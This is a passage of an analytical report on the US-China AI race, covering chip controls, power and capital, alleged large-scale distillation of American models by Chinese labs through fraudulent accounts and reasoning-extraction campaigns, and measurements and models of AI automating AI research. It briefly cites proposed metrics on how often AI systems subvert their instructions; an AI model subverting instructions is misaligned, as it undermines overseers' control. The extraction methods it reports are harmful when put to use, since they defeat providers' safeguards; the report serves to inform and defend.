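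The rule could matter a lot, because the leading Chinese developers still seem to train their best models mainly on American chips. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin heard that frontier training relied largely on Blackwell-class chips in offshore data centres. Practitioners there described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. Some chips also enter China illegally. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

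Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train its models. In May 2026, Anthropic cited US government and media reports that the company trained its latest model on banned American chips, while JPMorganChase described DeepSeek's V4 model as reportedly trained on Huawei chips. Most of the evidence on foreign chips comes from interviews and press reports, and it is too thin to support a percentage.

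### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have shown that they can train large models on domestic chips. China Telecom used a cluster of 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips to train a model with 285 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. Engineers from the two companies adapted the model's design to the chips' strengths, which made training 15% to 30% faster. DeepSeek's researchers have rated the 910C at 60% of an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to about 4,900 H100s. By McGuire's count, xAI's data centre in Memphis had more than 50 times as much computing power in late 2025.

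Meituan, best known for food delivery, worked on a larger scale and in June finished training its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese chips. This account and the one about China Telecom come from the state-run Global Times, not from company documents, and the newspaper presents both as signs of self-reliance. The newspaper gives no training times, failure rates or test scores, which would help show how much the companies lost by using domestic chips.

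Some support comes from outside the state media. Triolo, who visited the Shanghai conference, writes that Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. But he expects developers such as Moonshot to keep their main pre-training runs on Nvidia chips for as long as they can get them, and to move smaller jobs to domestic chips first. In a better-known trial, Zhipu used 100,000 domestic chips to run the finished GLM-5.3-Flash model for users, which is easier than training.

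Developers can also get more work out of each chip. The 55-fold efficiency gain that MiniMax's founder described came partly from sparse attention, a method in which a model considers only a small part of the preceding text at each step. MiniMax's version uses only about 0.2% of the data in the calculation. The redesigned system also uses solid-state drives in its computation. Global Times doesn't explain what the 55-fold figure measures, and such savings are usually greatest when a model processes very long texts. The founder's main complaint was a lack of computing power, which suggests that the redesign did not make training a frontier model 55 times cheaper.

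More efficient methods also do less to close the gap than they appear to, because Chinese developers publish many of them and American companies can apply them to far more chips. A method narrows the gap only if the latecomer keeps it secret or benefits from it more than the leader does.

### Power, people and capital

Electricity is China's clearest advantage, and the gap is growing. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States added about 49, according to the two countries' energy agencies, though much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which are intermittent. China also makes most of the world's transformers, switchgear and batteries for data centres.

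The United States has more data-centre capacity than China, 53.7 gigawatts to 31.9, counting data centres of every kind. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, a high estimate that includes cooling, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need only 3 gigawatts. China can power far more AI chips than it can get. China's advantage in electricity would start to matter if American companies had to leave chips switched off for lack of power.

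The two countries are much closer in talent. Chan's testimony includes a chart from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in which Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Counts like this can include Chinese people who work in the United States. The chip shortage also forces engineers in China to spend time adapting models to domestic chips.

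Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The count covers investors' stakes in private companies, so it leaves out government guidance funds and most of what established companies spend from their own revenue. Adding Chinese state money would narrow the gap but leave it large. If state funds had invested twice as much as private investors did in China, U.S. private investment would still have been nearly eight times the combined Chinese total.

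Spending by large companies is similarly unequal. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned a total of $650 billion for 2026. The four American companies' planned total for that one year exceeds the $589 billion that China's planning agency expects the whole country to spend on computing from 2026 to 2030.

These amounts partly reflect the chip shortage. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they can't get enough chips to fill their data centres. DeepSeek's fundraising fits that view. The company raised $7.4 billion in June and by October was seeking at least $12 billion more, perhaps $15 billion, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg, CNBC and others. Together, the two rounds would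 exceed all the private AI investment Stanford counted in China in 2025. The strongest Chinese developers can evidently raise large sums but may struggle to turn the money into computing power.

### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

McGuire thinks the controls are working. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. He also notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of American chips "huge, really huge".

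Others think the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. Chan accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI in the short run, but argues that they made chip self-sufficiency a national priority and may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The broker Bernstein forecasts that China's production of AI chips will exceed its demand by 2028, Forkast reports.

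Market share is weak evidence for this argument, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia has to leave a market, even if Huawei makes no more chips. Revenue is a better measure, but Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in $12 billion about every ten days. Bernstein's forecast is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's unless Bernstein means a surplus of weaker chips for running models, which could exist alongside a shortage of good ones for training. The controls are also not the only cause of China's chip drive. In 2014 Beijing set out to lead the world in semiconductors, and its own import restrictions now guarantee Huawei customers.

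The controls may well slow China's AI developers now and strengthen its chipmakers later. Whether they are good policy then depends largely on timing. If AI systems take over AI research within two or three years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will be too late to matter for this race. If progress takes decades, the United States may have given up a large market for only a temporary lead. Graylin judges that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

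### What state money can and cannot buy

State money can relieve some of these shortages within a year or two. It can pay for power, buildings, salaries and the work of adapting models to Chinese chips. It can also keep memory makers and chip factories running through years of losses, as it did with shipyards.

The shortages of EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory will take much longer to fix. JPMorganChase describes building a domestic chip-equipment industry as "a generational undertaking, not a five-year plan". Suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have decades of experience that China can't buy, partly because their governments have joined the export controls. China can fund attempts to make these things itself, but each attempt takes time, and a failure may mean redesigning a machine with thousands of parts.

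The Chinese state can also decide who gets the available chips. If one developer got all of Huawei's 2026 output, it would have the equivalent of about three of xAI's Memphis data centres as they stood in late 2025. But half of those chips are designed for reading prompts, and giving one developer the rest would leave other Chinese companies short. Still, some concentration is plausible, because Triolo expects the government to help allocate advanced chip production among Huawei and other designers.

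Beijing could ease the shortage of computing power most quickly, at almost no cost to the state, by admitting the 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia and Washington still allowed their delivery, Chinese developers would immediately gain more computing power than Huawei produces in eight months. But China would depend more on American chips, and demand for Huawei's would weaken.

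## What a follower gains by copying the leader

The leader has to run the experiments that fail as well as the ones that work. If only one of ten equally promising designs works, a company testing them one at a time needs 5.5 attempts on average to find it. A follower that learns which design worked needs only one. How much a follower saves in practice depends on how it learns from the leader, since it can get ideas by some routes and finished skills by others.

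### Papers, models and people

A follower can learn the leader's ideas from published research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone could use it. But papers seldom include the training data, the failed attempts or the engineering tricks that keep a large training run from crashing. The leading American companies also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the hardware.

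Developers who copy an open-weight model get a finished product, but usually not the data and code needed to train a better version from scratch. The best American models are closed, so open-weight models now mostly help Chinese developers learn from one another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese company has copied skills from an American model, the others can train on that company's model.

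Researchers who change jobs bring know-how that papers leave out. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, moved to ByteDance to lead AI research, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Such researchers can tell a new employer which approaches don't work, but they can't lawfully take code or data, and their knowledge goes out of date as their former colleagues make further progress.

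A follower also gains just from knowing that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that solved harder problems by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI hid the reasoning and kept the training method secret, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek had probably begun the work before o1 came out, but once o1 had shown everyone that the approach worked, it could commit more money with less risk than MITI had taken on the Fifth Generation.

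### Distillation and theft

Distillation passes on skills without the methods that produced them. According to CNAS, a follower can use a stronger model to write practice material, demonstrate reasoning, clean up training data and grade its own model's attempts. Grading matters most for long tasks, because only a capable model can judge whether, say, a rewritten program still does everything the original did.

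A small amount of well-chosen training data can improve a model a lot. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other American institutions trained one of Alibaba's open models on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Alibaba's model was already good, though, and the examples probably drew out existing abilities more than they added new ones.

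Distillation is also cheap compared with the research behind the model. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first set of accusations contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for the output of its mid-sized Sonnet models, they would cost $2 million to $6 million. CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run in the hundreds of millions. The price of an answer mainly reflects the cost of running the model, so a rival that buys answers pays little of the cost of developing the model.

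A follower can steal almost anything stored digitally. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China. Stolen model weights would be even more valuable because they would give a follower all of a model's skills at once, and the leader couldn't cut off access. But the follower would need chips to run the model, which would soon be out of date, as the Soviet copies of IBM's computers were.

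### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Most of the documented cases concern distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a memo described in Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the first detailed accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified the companies through internet addresses and account records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

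In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much larger campaigns. It added Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the accused laboratories, bringing the total to seven, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). On 30 September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* by OpenAI described attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. People associated with Moonshot were at the core of these attempts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

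| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million exchanges, May to July |
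| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 3.4 million exchanges, June and July |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, possibly others | 16,000 extraction requests in July |

These numbers don't measure how much the companies learned. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted an extraction pattern, and said they were "not necessarily successful". The exchanges Anthropic counted may include some that never became training data. For example, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's.

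The amount of data also varied widely between companies. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges in the February cases. If each company's exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek got between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, while MiniMax got at least 118 billion. Epoch AI estimates that R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good answers, used 6.4 billion tokens of data. DeepSeek's estimated share is smaller than that, although CNAS notes that even a third of the tokens in all the February cases would far exceed R1's fine-tuning data.

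The US government has gone further than the companies. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed or funded them, and awareness alone doesn't make distillation part of a public-private partnership.

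### The replies and the outside evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not initially respond to the February accusations, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that probably included AI-written text.

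The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build it. Moonshot denied this, and one of its employees joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release and K3's. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes experts who pointed out that nobody owns a copyright in a model's output. By the dates that scaling01 used, the gap between Fable and K3 was 37 days. Either period is too short to pre-train a model of that size, so the timing is evidence against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable. Moonshot could still have used Fable to improve K3, because a developer can add copied material during post-training, the last stage.

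Outsiders have found some support for the accusations. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model trained on Claude's answers would be expected to do this, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many Claude conversations on the web. Independent researchers showed in early July that hidden reasoning could be recovered from American models, and the providers then fixed the weakness. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found Chinese research that openly describes imitating Western models' reasoning. This evidence shows that the practice is feasible and that Chinese researchers discuss it, but not how much any particular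 company did it.

The government's evidence is uneven. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can use without a fraudulent account. On K3, the advisory repeats the claim about Fable. Yet Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class, and Infobae describes an abandoned attempt by Zhipu to distill Fable. Anthropic presented selected cases, so the government may know of others, but it has not published its proof.

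The newest and least certain allegation came in late October, when The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the report was based on anonymous sources and that nobody has published logs or training data to confirm it.

Several Chinese developers very probably did carry out large-scale distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in saying so, but they describe similar behaviour on separate systems, and the Chinese developers are unlikely to have kept buying answers they didn't find useful. How much the distillation helped is unknown. CNAS explains that measuring this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and no outsider has the data or the money.

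### Can a follower skip the earlier steps?

The economist Parker Whitfill has used the follower's advantage to question whether self-improving AI would give the leader a permanent lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower that gains access to GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If each generation costs $10 billion, the leader spends $30 billion to get from GPT-6 to GPT-9, while the follower spends $10 billion.

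A follower can also benefit without distillation by using the leader's model to do research. Something like this is already happening on a small scale. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and research model designs. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software.

The leader could keep the follower from catching up by using GPT-8 only internally and selling an older model. The follower would then use GPT-7 to build its own GPT-8 while the leader used GPT-8 to build GPT-9. The follower would still save money, but it would stay about one generation behind. This strategy would fail if someone stole the weights, because the follower would then have GPT-8 too.

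Rationing access is a milder version of the same defence. A laboratory full of AI researchers would need an enormous number of answers, so a limit on volume would hurt it more than it would hurt ordinary customers. The evidence that such limits work is mixed. Alibaba's alleged campaign reached nearly three million exchanges a day before Anthropic stopped it. In CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that new defences have since cut extraction by 90% to 99%, but that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them.

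The leader could also sell narrower products, such as a system that designs drugs but can't do AI research. This would work in some fields, but it is difficult in software because coding tools are among the most valuable AI products, and many of the skills that make them useful are also needed to build AI training systems. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, but a model often can't detect what a piece of code is for.

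The strongest reply is that a follower needs compute to use what it copies. Even with GPT-8's weights, it would have to run thousands of copies as researchers, test their ideas and then train GPT-9. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would need ten months for a training run that takes the leader one. Distillation saves some compute because the leader's chips produce the data, but the follower still has to train on it. Anthropic argues that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute. Moonshot stopped accepting new users within days of K3's launch because it ran out of capacity. Kratsios accused Moonshot of both distillation and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips in the same statement.

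Whitfill's argument therefore refutes the claim that self-improvement alone makes a lead permanent. Whether a follower keeps up still depends on what the leader releases and how many chips the follower has.

### Selling access or keeping it secret

Keeping the best models secret is expensive, because the leader's companies need revenue to pay for data centres. A company that withheld its best model would lose income and customers to its rivals. Selling the model would help pay for the next one, but followers could learn from it. Even blocking suspected copiers costs money. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million. Some legitimate developers also had to change their software to meet the new rules.

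When one company makes its models harder to copy, copiers may also just switch to another company's. According to the reporting on GPT-6 Astra, Chinese developers turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had become harder to copy. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which resell access to American models, have less reason to be strict. CNAS notes that they profit from offering many developers' models, including Chinese ones, and that their privacy promises to customers make it harder for the developers to spot misuse.

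Not all American companies agree that distillation needs a crackdown. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter defending it as an essential technique and asking for narrow rules against unlawful extraction. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who says the accusers lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The US government has hesitated too. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, it was preparing in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but didn't do so.

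Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in its chip controls. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely, which is at the low end of that range. Both figures are judgements, but they suggest that copying and access to American chips together keep China at least half a year closer to the United States than it would otherwise be.

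### Why copying doesn't lead to overtaking

A follower may beat the leader at particular tasks, as K3 did in web-page design, even though it can't copy what the leader hasn't discovered yet. It can combine the strengths of several American models, as the US agencies say Chinese developers try to do, or start from copied skills and improve them through its own practice and grading. To get ahead overall, it needs original research and enough compute to test it.

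Chinese laboratories do such research, and some of it has been useful to Americans. With R1, DeepSeek published a working method for training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. OpenAI had trained a reasoning model first but kept its method secret, so DeepSeek's was new to most researchers. The Allen Institute built on a DeepSeek training algorithm for Olmo 3, one of the most open American models. In September 2025 DeepSeek also released a form of sparse attention that let it cut its prices by more than half. Zhipu later adopted the technique.

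Some ideas have passed between American and Chinese laboratories in both directions. In 2024 an American researcher introduced Muon, a faster method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. In 2025 Moonshot modified it and used it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, without the sudden instabilities that can ruin large training runs. The next year, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Most of this Chinese work makes models cheaper to train or run, as one would expect from laboratories short of chips. It is harder to name a major new capability that appeared first in a Chinese model.

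## Evidence and theory on automating AI research

A latecomer that copies the leader may have to keep up with faster progress as AI takes over the leader's research. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code inside the leading American laboratories, and progress at Anthropic had sped up. It is much less clear whether such a speed-up will lead to further ones.

### How much of the work AI does

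AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Research involves much more than code, so the share of whole projects that AI completes is more informative. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

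OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, the company's research staff worked more hours in total than their AI agents did. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more compute by August.

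The agents still need a lot of help. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little of the high-level planning. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

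Chinese laboratories have described similar systems in less detail. When MiniMax released its M2.7 model in March 2026, it said the model could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow in the company's reinforcement learning research. Zhipu aims to build a "fully self-training" model but has not yet done so. No outside group seems to have measured research speed at a Chinese laboratory, so the evidence below comes almost entirely from American companies.

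### More code, but not as many more products

Two studies from 2026 show why measures of code output can mislead. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them than before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

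After code is written, people have to review it, test it and decide what is worth building before they release a product. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint.

Anthropic has also reported an eightfold increase in code output. In an analysis published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa examined what this could mean for research. If coding is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would have spent most of the time they saved on that other work. Coding must then have become at least 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. If extra code is valuable by itself, a much smaller gain in coding speed could also explain the eightfold increase. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

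Experiments with a comparison group would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, so many developers refused to work without AI that METR considered the results unreliable. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure the time spent on each task when a developer ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

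### Measuring the pace of progress

METR then tried to measure how fast a whole laboratory was progressing. For eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, making roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

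Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) give several figures behind that conclusion:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
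| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

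Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. A change in training method may be one of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had largely developed before agents did much research.

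Staff estimates of AI's effect on productivity add little evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers such answers very weak evidence. Employees gave their answers with little thought, and a person who does their own tasks faster doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

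The main weakness of the assessment is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing what drove the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". But there is some reason to think the company's public statements had understated the speed-up. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

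The result also surprised people who follow the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

More routine measurement would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several concern safety, such as how often AI systems subvert their instructions and whether people still make the high-stakes decisions. The most useful for judging acceleration are how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and how much of the research budget goes to machines instead of people. Companies could collect most of these data now. Because some are commercially sensitive, the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry.

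### The feedback loop

The idea that AI could speed up AI research dates to the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

His argument leaves open how large each improvement would be, and an explosion requires gains that don't shrink too fast. If the first machine built a successor 10% better than itself, that successor built one 5% better, and the gains kept halving, the machines would level off at about 21% better than the first.

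The modern version of the loop starts with an AI system that can do a researcher's whole job. Its developer runs as many copies as the available chips allow, and the copies find software improvements that make the system more capable or let it run on less computing power. The same chips can then run better copies, or more of them, which find further improvements without the developer first having to build a new data centre.

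The starting workforce of automated researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all its chips for research and none to serve customers.

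Such a workforce would quickly use up the easy discoveries, and progress would slow unless the workforce grew fast enough to make up for that. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), co-authored by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses this condition in terms of r, the number of times software capability doubles each time research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

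The reason is that doubling the software also doubles the research workforce. If r is 1.4, keeping up the same pace through the next doubling takes 2^(1/1.4), or about 1.64, times as much effort, because ideas get harder to find. The better software supplies twice as much effort, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.6, the same pace takes 3.2 times as much effort, which is more than the software supplies, so the next doubling comes later.

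In Chan and colleagues' version of the model, the growth rate of software quality A is c × A^(λ − β). Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed things up, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, c is a constant, and r is λ / β. The paper averages estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and sets the first doubling to take 4.5 months. The first column below uses those numbers, and the other two change only λ.

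| Doubling of software quality | r about 1.4 | r = 1 | r about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 39 |
| Time for all nine | about 17 months | about 40 months | about 12½ years |

In the first column, progress is more than ten times as fast as today's after about a year and a half. In the third, software still improves about 500-fold, but progress keeps slowing. The acceleration in the first column can't last forever, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

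There is little evidence on the value of r. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, put it between 1.2 and 1.9 in the three fields, but the 90% ranges for two of the fields include values below 1. They measured research effort by counting people who had published in each field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. The estimates also leave out gains from post-training and better tools, so the true r could be higher.

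The average λ of 1.40 is also hard to accept, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, so one would expect less than twice the speed, and Whitfill himself caps λ at 1 in another model. With that cap and β left at 1.01, r would be 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. A proper estimate with the cap would change β too, so this isn't evidence that r is below 1, but it does show how easily the estimate can cross the threshold.

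One likely reason for such a high λ is that compute grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would make the estimate of r too high.

### Whether compute would hold research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, adding a million automated researchers may only lengthen the wait for chips. Whether this stops AI from speeding up its own development depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for example by helping researchers choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

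Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Substitution is fairly easy when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, more of either input is of limited use without more of the other.

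The model in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combines compute K and labour L into research output. With equal weights on the two, the formula is

output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

With compute fixed at 1 and labour (L) starting at 1, output also starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, output is 2L / (1 + L), which stays below 2 however much labour grows. If σ is 2, output is ((1 + √L) / 2)², which grows without limit.

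| AI labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

At the lower elasticity, unlimited AI labour at most doubles research output. This limit comes from giving labour and compute equal weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter, output could at most quadruple. At the higher elasticity, with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output about thirtyfold.

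Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute in those years. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes.

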